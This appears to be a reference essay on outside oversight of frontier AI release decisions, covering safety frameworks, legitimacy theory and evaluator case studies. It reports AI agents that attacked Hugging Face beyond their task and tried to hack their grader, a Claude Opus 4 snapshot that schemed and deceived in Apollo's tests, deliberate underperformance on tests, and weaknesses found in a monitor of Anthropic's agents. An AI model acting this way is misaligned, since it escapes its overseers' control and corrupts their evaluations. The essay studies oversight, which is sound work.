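# Outside Oversight of Frontier AI Release Decisions: Legitimacy, Functions and Influence

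## How a frontier model comes to be released, and what it means to contest a release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train such models. The company that trains a model, its developer, also makes the release decision, which covers whether to offer the model outside the company, when, to whom and with what safeguards. The US government reviews some advanced models before release, but developers take part voluntarily, as Axios reported in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

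An attack made possible by a frontier model can harm people who have no connection with the developer, have never used the model and had no say in its release. The release rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concern "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's employees can raise concerns through an internal policy, while people outside the company mostly have to rely on the press, the courts and their elected representatives. A recognised outside critic would be a person or body not employed by the developer, whose role includes objecting to its decisions. Whether such critics would improve on the current arrangement depends partly on political philosophy and partly on what they manage to do in practice.

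### From the last training run to public access

Developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks they intend to test for and the safeguards they intend to require before release. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework. These frameworks are now also relevant to developers' legal duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) published an account of how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

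OpenAI's April 2025 version sets out the steps of a release in order. Its two central reports are similar to ones in Anthropic's policy, so it is a fair guide to the process at least at these two companies.

Training produces a series of saved versions of a model, known as checkpoints. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on the candidate in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the model's capacity to speed up AI research itself. The testers use a version that rarely refuses requests, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model. They treat the score as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because better tools may draw out more later. If doubt remains, OpenAI can turn to "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations.

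The scores help determine whether a model has reached either of two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, for instance by giving someone with basic technical training real help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it introduces a new kind of threat. A cybersecurity example is a model that finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

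OpenAI's staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's leaders. If a model is over a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each path to harm, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or different terms of release. Its members are supposed to keep their requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

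The executives then decide. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine AI companies, recommends that OpenAI remove the leadership's ability to override its advisers. The institute also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

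Once a developer decides to release a model, it publishes a safety report, usually called a system card. OpenAI commits to disclosing the scope and results of its tests and its reasons for releasing the model, though it may redact or summarise these to protect intellectual property or safety. Access tends to widen in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff and systems) and external deployment. A developer can also restrict access to a model and release a safer one to the public. Anthropic restricted Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, in June 2026.

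Developers can loosen or rewrite these commitments. OpenAI's framework permits the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, judges that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework called for the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI expected to revise the text before any model reached that level. In August 2026, after its Astra model had come near the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after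 the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Updating rules written for weaker models may be sensible, but the company that writes the rules also judges its own models against them and sells those models.

That arrangement fits poorly with practice in older industries, where an organisation is supposed to decide how much risk is acceptable before measuring the risk against that standard. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature stage by stage and concluded that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often depart from established risk management, or may even undermine it.

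### Where an outsider could still change the outcome

The earliest chance to contest a release comes during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. An outsider who could read that documentation could object before the model had its full abilities.

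A model can cause harm while it is deployed only inside the company that developed it, because it may write code and operate on real networks there, and could pursue something its developers did not intend. This risk is easy to overlook because the public doesn't see internal deployment. OpenAI's framework addresses it in part by requiring safeguards against misbehaviour by a model rated High in cybersecurity before large-scale internal use. The Future of Life Institute nonetheless recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after".

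While the tests are running, outside evidence can still change the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI largely determines whether there is any such evidence. It brings in outside testers if it judges that a release warrants them, and its advisory group "may opt" to consult independent experts. Outsiders would probably have the most material for an objection between the group's recommendation and the executives' decision, when both reports are complete and the release is still undecided. The framework provides for outside testing and expert opinion, but it does not give outsiders a hearing at that point. Once a system card appears, objectors can only argue for narrower access or withdrawal.

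An objection is less effective when it comes late. Some harm is permanent, and a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies. Customers build products on a released model, so withdrawing it is more disruptive than postponing it would have been. The burden of argument also shifts from the developer, which has to show before release that its safeguards suffice, to the critic, who then has to show that the problems are serious enough to justify taking away something people already use. The same shift happens on a smaller scale inside the company once its engineers rely on a model.

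Late objections have the advantage that real use reveals faults that tests miss. A developer can also still switch off a model that runs on its own servers. Few outsiders have the power to order this, but within days of Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered the model's suspension under an export-control directive, citing national security.

### Supplying evidence and having standing

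An evaluator is an organisation that tests models or safety practices and reports its findings. METR is a nonprofit best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research studies whether models might "covertly work against their developers' intentions", a phrase quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models and researches their risks.

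OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) illustrates what evaluators ordinarily do. For GPT-5, outside teams received early checkpoints, in some cases without the usual safeguards, and some could read the model's written reasoning. They tested for hacking ability and deception, among other things. OpenAI offered them payment that did not depend on the results. It also had them sign confidentiality agreements, and reviewed and approved what they wanted to publish.

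A critic with standing has a recognised right to raise an objection that the decision-maker must deal with under known rules. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model deliberately scores badly on dangerous tasks. Its role may end once it gives the finding to the developer. If it had standing, it could also argue that the release should wait until somebody has explained the result, and the developer would have to reply, postpone the release, or defend itself before a third party. The same organisation could be both evaluator and critic.

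OpenAI's review of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published in 2025, is an intermediate case. The company had trained versions of the model for harmful tasks to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. It then asked outside reviewers to criticise the method over several weeks. Their advice changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. However, OpenAI gave these responses voluntarily, and the advice concerned how to test the model, which is a narrower question than whether to release it.

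Six levels of standing make it easier to compare such cases. The ordering is this reference's own.

| Level | What the outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has no recognised role | The Future of Life Institute grades developers, and none of them has to act on its grade. |
| 1 | May examine and publish | METR tested GPT-5 and published a report after OpenAI had reviewed it. |
| 2 | Can demand a written answer | The gpt-oss reviewers come close: OpenAI gave reasons for rejecting advice, by choice. |
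| 3 | Can delay a release | US officials come close, with up to 30 days' access before release under a voluntary scheme, according to Axios. |
| 4 | Can appeal to a body that decides | A resident near a planned American nuclear reactor can seek a hearing before a licensing board. |
| 5 | Can block a release | The US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5. |

The scale ranks outsiders by formal power, which may not match their influence. An evaluator at level 1 with an alarming and well-supported finding might influence a developer's decision more than a critic at level 2 who receives only a polite refusal. A higher level does not always include the lower ones. A government department, for example, may be able to stop a release without having seen the developer's internal tests. The scale also does not show whom an outsider represents. A body with a veto could use it for purposes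 that have little to do with the people at risk.

### Legitimacy and perceived legitimacy

A decision is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept it, even if they disagree with it. The loser of a fair election is in roughly that position. Some political philosophers hold that part of this reason comes from having a real opportunity to contest the decision. Perceived legitimacy is the extent to which people regard a decision as rightfully made, whether or not it is.

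An oversight arrangement can gain public trust without deserving it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four independent assessors would examine its internal models and safeguards. A newspaper reader who noticed little beyond the word "independent" could easily conclude that outsiders now had the company under proper scrutiny, and might think better of its next release. Yet OpenAI can withhold some information from Apollo Research and selects which of its staff Apollo may interview, as Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The reader would then have gained more confidence than the arrangement justified. The assessments can still be useful, since a limited inspection can find a serious fault. But a rise in public trust is weak evidence that an arrangement deserves trust, and OpenAI, in its 2025 account of external testing,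 named trust as one of the things it hoped to gain.

### What made the question urgent in 2026

In 2026, models acquired abilities that alarmed governments and banks as well as existing critics. Mythos identified thousands of unknown software flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks on them, in some runs for under $50, according to the Future of Life Institute. In early September, OpenAI was close to releasing Astra, the first model it had placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) also reached real computer systems during tests, so models could cause harm before release. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then asked for the outside scrutiny their critics had demanded, a commitment that others could hold them to.

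The best-known incident took place in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and they tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. ITPro reported that California's attorney general later sued OpenAI, calling the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

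In an essay published in September, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", whether or not other developers did the same. The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and wrote that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea on X and said that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

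By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but judged that the terms fell short of what Altman had promised on 12 September.

Access of this kind would put evaluators in a far better position to know whether a release is safe, but it is less clear that it would give them standing to contest it. Amodei's outline of their role includes verifying, reporting and assessing, but not a right to have an objection answered. He does want evaluators to confirm that developers have taken adequate time over safety, which raises the question of what happens if they decline to. Earlier in 2026, The Decoder reported, he called for mandatory testing by outside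 organisations, but the power to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks would go to a government agency.

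## The argument that a right to object makes a release legitimate

People usually accept power over them because they elected whoever holds it or agreed to the arrangement. Bystanders to the release of a frontier model have done neither. The argument for recognised outside critics is that a right to object could make up part of what is missing. It has four premises:

1. The release of a frontier model exposes people to a risk of severe harm that they have not agreed to and cannot practically avoid.
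2. A decision to impose such a risk is legitimate only if the decision-maker can justify it to the people who bear it.
3. The developer profits from the release and also judges whether its own justification is good enough.
4. A challenger who knows the evidence, does not depend on the developer and has a right to a reasoned answer can test that justification on behalf of the people at risk.

A release therefore has a better claim to legitimacy if such a challenger could have contested it. It could still be illegitimate, because a developer could answer every objection honestly and release something so dangerous that no procedure would excuse it.

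The premise about consent needs some care, since people often impose risks on strangers without their permission, as drivers do on pedestrians. But a single driver is very unlikely to kill thousands of people, and drivers obey traffic laws that pedestrians helped make. A harder complication is that delay can also hurt people. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its systems as well as help criminals break into them, and a challenger who argued only for caution would fail to represent the patients who would have benefited from the repairs.

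The premise about the developer judging its own case applies even if the developer acts in good faith, just as a judge who owns shares in one of the litigants has to step aside even if she is scrupulous. The usual defence of the developer is that it knows the model best. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, takes this seriously and accepts strong developer control over the release of dangerous capabilities, but warns of "authority without consequence", where the company that decides doesn't live with the results. Wang writes from a Canadian company and has business customers in mind, though the phrase applies at least as well to bystanders. The developer's knowledge is a good reason to hear its evidence first, but it doesn't show that the developer should also decide whether that evidence is sufficient.

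### Pettit and the public as editor

Much of the argument comes from Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the republican tradition, which holds that people are free only if they do not live at the mercy of someone else's will. Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, starts from public reasons, the considerations that everyone in a community accepts as relevant to its common affairs, even if they weigh them differently. A government can overlook a policy that public reasons support, or it can adopt a policy that serves only a faction and pass it off as the common good. Elections help prevent the first error because candidates compete to find policies people want. They do little to prevent the second, because a majority can pass a selfish policy and well-connected insiders can hide one. Pettit thinks that preventing the second error requires people to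 be able to challenge a decision with some prospect of success.

He compares the public to an author when it votes and to an editor when it raises challenges. Newspaper editors control what appears by rejecting or amending some articles, by leading writers to censor themselves in anticipation, and by choosing to let other articles through unchanged when they could have stopped them. An outside critic of AI releases might therefore have influence without ever filing an objection, if a developer's staff drop plans that they expect the critic to attack. But a critic whom everybody ignores could leave much the same public record, so telling the two apart requires evidence from inside the company.

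Pettit sets three preconditions for challenging a decision by argument. People need a stock of shared reasons, knowledge of what the decision-maker is doing and how it justifies this, and enough trust in some impartial forum to accept its rulings. AI releases meet these conditions unevenly. Safety frameworks provide some shared vocabulary about which harms matter, and system cards disclose part of the reasoning. The impartial forum is mostly missing, because the executives who decide on a release ordinarily also have the final say on complaints about it.

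The analogy with government also fails in one respect, because bystanders have no part in writing a developer's plans. Pettit thinks democracy requires that citizens both help to write the laws, through their representatives, and be able to contest them. A right to object would give bystanders at most the second of these powers.

### From governments to AI companies

*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) applies this reasoning to companies. Developers already consult the public. Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for the "constitution" that guides its Claude models, and OpenAI funded research on democratic ways of governing AI. Cohen and Suzor object that the company controls these exercises. It chooses the question, issues the invitations and decides what to do with the answer, so it can leave out whatever would disrupt its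 business. A developer could consult thousands of people on how politely a model should decline a request without asking them whether to release it.

Cohen and Suzor argue that real contestability depends on groups that can organise, power spread across bodies that check one another, and information from sources the company doesn't control. They suggest objective criteria for who may take part, rather than invitation alone, partly to keep out people acting in bad faith. They also doubt that a veto is always an improvement. A body that can overrule another has no formal incentive to explain itself, so a critic at level 5 of the scale of standing might give worse reasons than one at level 2, who can only offer reasons. Their design proposal draws on democratic theory and past failures, and they did not test whether companies that met their conditions made better decisions.

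### Four conditions for a fair decision

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin reached similar conclusions from a more practical starting point. Insurers and health services have to refuse some treatments, and reasonable people disagree about who should come first. Some would give more priority to the worst off, for instance, and others would rather produce the most health overall. According to Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, several countries had set up commissions to write down principles for such choices, and the principles proved too general to settle actual cases. He and Sabin thought that people who could not agree on principles might still agree on a fair process. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, name four conditions for one:

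- **Publicity:** the decision-maker makes its decisions and the grounds for them public.
- **Relevance:** the grounds are ones that the people affected can agree are relevant.
- **Revision and appeal:** people can challenge a decision, and the decision-maker can change it in light of new evidence and arguments.
- **Enforcement:** somebody makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

Suppose a developer has trained a model that can find and exploit flaws in hospital software. The developer has added filters to block requests to do this, and its executives want to release the model in ten days. An outside panel that has read the internal reports objects that the testers tried to bypass the filters only in English, and asks for a month's delay.

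To meet the publicity condition, the developer would publish its decision with the panel's objection and its answer to that objection. Daniels states the condition strictly: "There must be no secrets where justice is involved". This is harder to satisfy for a model release than for an insurance claim, because a full account of how the filters fail would show attackers how to get past them. The developer could publish the finding and the reasoning and show the attack details only to the panel. Someone other than the developer would then have to check that the withheld passages were dangerous and not merely embarrassing.

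The developer might give three reasons for refusing to wait: its filters stopped nearly every attack in English, hospitals need the model to repair their own systems, and a rival is about to launch. A patient could accept that the first two are relevant but disagree about how much weight they deserve. If the rival's launch would only reduce the developer's sales, it is no reason to expose a patient to risk. But the patient has some reason to care about the launch if customers would otherwise turn to a model with weaker safeguards.

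This condition would probably not settle the dispute. Rid, in *Justice and procedure*, finds that Daniels defines relevant reasons in several ways, one of them circular and the others too loose to determine an answer. Her example is a costly chemotherapy that gives about 60% of patients with advanced cancer two more months of life. Giving desperate patients a last chance is a relevant reason to pay for it, and poor value for money is a relevant reason to refuse, so either decision would meet the condition. In the imagined release, the condition would rule out the argument from lost sales, but the panel and the developer would still disagree about the month.

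Much therefore depends on revision and appeal. The developer might run the missing tests in other languages within the ten days and change its plans if the filters failed. If it refused, the panel would need someone else to decide. Revision and appeal would also have to remain available after the release, when new attacks come to light. Enforcement means that a contract, a regulator or a court holds the developer to this process when the schedule is tight.

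The panel never needs a veto. A right to a written answer (level 2 on the scale) could satisfy publicity and relevance. An appeal to a body that decides (level 4) would satisfy the remaining conditions if the developer had to obey the ruling.

One difference weakens the parallel between health rationing and a release. A health service that refuses one treatment can spend the money on another, so the people arguing at least share the goal of meeting patients' needs within a budget. A developer and a bystander share much less, and the developer earns money only if it releases the model. An outside challenge is therefore more necessary, but there are fewer reasons that both sides would accept.

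### Nobody authorised the critics

Voters can't remove METR as they can a minister, and most of the people a release might endanger have never heard of it. It is therefore unclear why its objections should count for more than anyone else's.

Pettit regards unelected groups that campaign for causes such as the environment or consumer protection as representatives of their supporters, and thinks they are probably more important as challengers than elected politicians are. They can be seen as representatives because they have to monitor how much support they have. An evaluator staffed by engineers has no comparable following, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

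A better defence of the evaluator is that a critic's need for a mandate grows with its power. If a critic has only the right to an answer, the strength of its objection depends on the evidence, so a stranger with good evidence should do as well as an elected delegate. A critic that can delay or block a release can harm other people, including those who would have benefited from the model, so it needs to explain who chose it. Wang's worry about authority without consequence would also apply to this critic, because it faces no consequences for a needless delay.

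A critic with little power still chooses which objections to raise, and a panel of security researchers may never think of the ones that matter to a nurse. Daniels discusses a study of committees that decided on new medical technologies, in which the single lay member of the cardiac committee was less effective than the three lay members of the cancer committee. Two committees are weak evidence, but they suggest that one invited citizen among a dozen engineers would not contribute much. Adding lay members, or opening membership by published criteria as Cohen and Suzor would, should widen the range of objections. It would not give the panel a mandate from everyone a model could harm, since those people may live in any country. The objection therefore seems to me overstated against a right to be answered but about right against a veto.

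### A private arrangement cannot create public authority

*The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (Pettit, 2019) defines the problem of legitimacy as how to morally justify the way a state exercises its monopoly of power over its citizens. A contract between a developer and an evaluator doesn't give them a right to decide which risks the public should run.

The contract can still serve a more modest purpose, because a private hearing could improve the justification for a release without giving anyone a right to command. This extends Pettit's reasoning that legitimacy is more basic than authority, and that a state has whatever authority it has because its use of power is justified. Daniels and Sabin did not confine their framework to governments, and *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* traces it to their 1997 article on insurers' legitimacy problem. Bystanders also resemble citizens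 in having no practical way to leave, since even people who don't use a model live in a world where others do.

The remaining objection concerns permanence. Daniels and Sabin's enforcement condition allows voluntary regulation, but Rid adds that decision-makers must not be able to change or abandon the procedure at their own convenience. A developer's promise fails that test if the developer can withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient. Cohen and Suzor give examples of how insecure such bodies are. Google dismantled its AI ethics board after employees objected to some of the appointments, and Twitter's Trust and Safety Council was dissolved after a change of owner. They suggest making gatekeepers more secure through legally required posts, appointment by independent committees and protection for whistleblowers. Pettit quotes an eighteenth-century radical, John Trenchard, who called people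 slaves where their magistrates "choose their own Rules". A developer that sets and changes the terms on which outsiders may criticise it is in roughly the same position as those magistrates, however good its intentions.

### Only safe outcomes matter

A good hearing before the release is little comfort to a patient whose hospital has just lost its records to an attack. A critic only delays the release of a safe model, and a fair procedure doesn't make a dangerous one safer.

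But nobody knows which it is when the decision is due. Rid distinguishes between kinds of fair procedure. In one of her examples, the person who cuts a cake gets the smallest piece, which more or less guarantees equal shares. In another, a criminal trial, there is also a definite right answer about whether the defendant did it, but the procedure sometimes gets it wrong. Whether a model's filters will hold is a question of fact, like guilt, and a well-informed opponent is one way of finding out. Someone who cares only about safety therefore has a reason to want a challenger, provided the challenger is good at the job.

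Some of the disagreement is about values, since two people may accept the same estimate of the danger and still differ on whether faster medical research is worth that danger. For such cases, Rid suggests that principles of justice rule out some options and a fair procedure chooses among the rest. People who lose can then accept the decision as legitimate even if they still disagree with it. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* gives the example of accepting a "not guilty" verdict while still believing that the defendant committed the crime.

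Pettit would go further, because he denies that good results, or expert and virtuous rulers, are enough to make a state legitimate. Citizens could have both and still be in the state's power. A reader who finds this too demanding can reject it and still accept the practical case for a challenger.

But the practical case depends on the overseers' competence. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that oversight presupposes an overseer who can evaluate the system independently, and that recent models can detect tests and change their behaviour. Rost also rated six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to developers' voluntary commitments, and found legitimacy and affected people's ability to contest decisions more consistently weak than the ability to correct or halt a system. Rost alone made these ratings, using a framework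 of Rost's own design, and offers them as hypotheses. The point about competence doesn't depend on them. If critics cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one, their objections will delay both about equally, so a reader who cares mainly about outcomes should want better tests before more hearings.

### Trust without better decisions

The last objection is that a visible critic might increase public trust in a developer without changing its decisions. Psychologists have studied something similar for decades in research on "voice", the opportunity to give one's views to whoever is deciding.

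*Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) reports the most relevant experiment. Undergraduates worked on a task with a target set by the experimenter. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it could no longer make a difference, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than did those who never spoke. The students' sense of control explained only part of the effect that speaking had on their ratings.

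Bies reports in *Beyond 'Voice'* that people also judge a procedure fairer when the decision-maker justifies the decision, and that this effect is separate from the effect of voice. *An integrative framework*, a research review by Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), reports that the fairness of a result matters more for satisfaction with that result, while the fairness of the procedure matters more for opinions of the institution. *High procedural fairness*, citing work by Mark and Folger, notes that when people think a procedure is fair, their support for the institution depends less on whether the result suits them. A developer with a fair-looking process might therefore lose less goodwill after a bad release than one without.

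Voice can also backfire. In experiments in the 1970s, Robert Folger and others found a "frustration effect": people who had their say and then received a bad outcome could end up more resentful than people who were never asked, particularly once they learned that others also thought the outcome unfair. In *Elaborating Procedural Fairness*, Folger, Cropanzano and colleagues (1996) acknowledged that conflicting data had called the role of voice into question. This suggests that a developer risks causing resentment if it consults people without seriously considering their objections, though the consultation may still make a release seem legitimate if nobody finds out.

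*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested how legitimate American Facebook users found four ways of moderating social media. The researchers showed each participant several moderation decisions, each attributed at random to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants saw expert panels as more legitimate than juries or algorithms, although the researchers had reason to expect juries to do best because juries are both independent and democratic. Whether participants agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it. Pan and colleagues concluded that expert oversight can help, but that platforms may struggle to find a process all users accept when the content itself divides them.

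Because participants were randomised and reacted only to a description of a panel, this is good evidence that an expert label alone can raise perceived legitimacy, but not that expert panels make better decisions. People may rely more on the label when the decision is about a model release than when it is about content moderation, because hardly anyone can look at a frontier model and form a view on whether it is safe, as a Facebook user can on whether a post should stay up. Nobody seems to have tested this.

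The voice experiments are harder to apply to a release. The students spoke for themselves about a task they were doing, while bystanders to a release would at best have someone else speak for them. The stakes were tiny, and the researchers measured opinions. Brockner and Wiesenfeld say that they study people's perceptions of justice, not any objective standard. The experiments do establish that people can feel fairly treated by a procedure in which they had no influence, so public trust does not prove that an outside critic works.

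A case from health policy suggests that the gap also exists outside the laboratory. *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* examined the Israeli committee that recommends which new treatments public insurance should cover. The committee had stable public support, mainly for its professionalism and transparency, although no statute required it to publish its decisions or reasons and it only partly met Daniels and Sabin's enforcement condition. The committee may well deserve this support, but people evidently gave it without waiting for full enforcement, which would stop the committee from abandoning its other safeguards.

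One reply is that trust is useful in itself. Pettit's third precondition is confidence in the forum, and a panel that nobody believes can't settle anything. A better reply is to make the developer publish each objection and its answer. A journalist could then count how often the developer gave way and judge whether its reasons were good, and people could base their trust on performance. This would also make it easier to notice co-optation, where critics become less critical once a company has taken them in. But this reply works only if critics are free to publish, and evaluators normally work under confidentiality agreements.

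### What the argument needs from the facts

Nothing in Pettit or in Daniels and Sabin can show that a particular outside body does what the argument expects of it. For that, at least five things have to be true:

1. The body can raise an unwelcome objection without losing its appointment or its funding.
2. It sees the evidence on which the developer relies, and sees it before the decision.
3. It can tell the public what it objected to and why, even if the developer would prefer silence.
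4. The developer has to respond, under rules that it cannot drop at will.
5. Objections, or the expectation of them, have changed when a model came out, who could use it or which safeguards it had.

The last is the hardest to establish, since developers seldom announce the releases they thought better of.

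## Outside evaluators at Anthropic

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it disclosed that Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early version of the model, which is about as close as an evaluator can come to contesting a release. METR has since reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments, and in October 2026 it placed six people inside the company. These evaluators see far more than Apollo did, but their power over the release decision has grown much less than their access.

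### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo tested whether an early snapshot of the model would scheme, or covertly pursue a goal, in situations where deceiving people would help it reach that goal. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. But the snapshot schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

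Anthropic responded in the same document that its staff had already seen much the same behaviour in this snapshot. They attributed most of it to a fault that made the snapshot follow harmful instructions in its system prompt far too readily. A system prompt is the text that sets up a model before a user's first message. Anthropic had not yet mitigated this fault when Apollo ran its tests, and most of the tests involved system prompts. The company then released a later version of the model.

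This explanation is plausible, but Apollo never got to check it because Anthropic did not bring Apollo back to test the final model. Anthropic itself judged that the problem was under control and made the release decision. It did apply stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, as a precaution. Those safeguards mainly protect against theft of the model's weights and misuse for weapons, so they did not address Apollo's concern that the model itself was deceptive.

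Anthropic followed Apollo's advice in a narrow sense, since it did not release the snapshot Apollo had warned about. However, an early snapshot is rarely the version a developer means to sell, and Anthropic already knew about the fault. Apollo's warning may still have helped people inside the company who wanted more time to fix it. If Apollo had been entitled to a written answer, it could have asked for evidence that the fix worked, most obviously a repeat of its own tests.

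Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the advice. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic launched the model with a full safety report while Google and OpenAI were being criticized for late or missing ones. But the public learned of Apollo's objection only once the model was on sale.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR took on the different task of criticising Anthropic's reasoning. In a risk report, Anthropic sets out its case for how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, given their abilities, their behaviour and the company's safeguards. METR reads the report, usually along with non-public material, and publishes a review.

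The pilot review, from October 2025, concerned the risk that a model would commit sabotage by deliberately undermining the work or the controls of the people using it. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. Anthropic revised its report during the process, and METR revised its review. METR conceded that its methods would not have worked if a developer had tried to game them, so the result depended partly on Anthropic's good faith.

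In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text. It thought Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. Anthropic revised this report too, and METR published reviews of both versions.

METR also tried working from inside the company that month. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. It also stresses that the assessment was limited, because very few people looked at a narrow range of activity for a short time.

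The sharpest disagreement came in May, over Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) replied that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Much of the evidence came from a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, and METR objected to its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no". More fundamentally, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, well before it automated research completely.

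METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but its own tests of the model supported that conclusion, as did the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A simple pass or fail would have hidden METR's objection. A weak argument for a true conclusion does little harm the first time, but a developer that gets used to such arguments could rely on one when the conclusion is false.

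METR published an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to correct the public report along the lines they had discussed. Anthropic could still keep evidence from the public by leaving it out of the report, which a right to comment on redactions does little to address. In the updated review, METR noted that the report drew heavily on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had summarised or left out, and that METR had not assessed whether leaving them out was appropriate.

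By August, Anthropic had made further changes. Its *Risk Report* (2026) sets out a new threshold for the automation of AI research, and changes to how the company redacts information and to the governance and review of its risk reports. Some of these changes fit METR's criticisms, but Anthropic may have had other reasons for making them.

These reviews came too late to change the release of the models they discussed. METR published its sabotage review five months after Opus 4 came out, and Opus 4.6 was already in use when METR criticised the case for its safety. The reviews improved Anthropic's account of risks it had already decided to take. They could still affect later releases if Anthropic's staff learned to expect the same criticism.

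### The terms of October 2026

Anthropic and METR agreed on much broader access in the autumn after some difficult negotiations, and Anthropic announced the terms on 15 October. Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, said that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were concerned about their trade secrets. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

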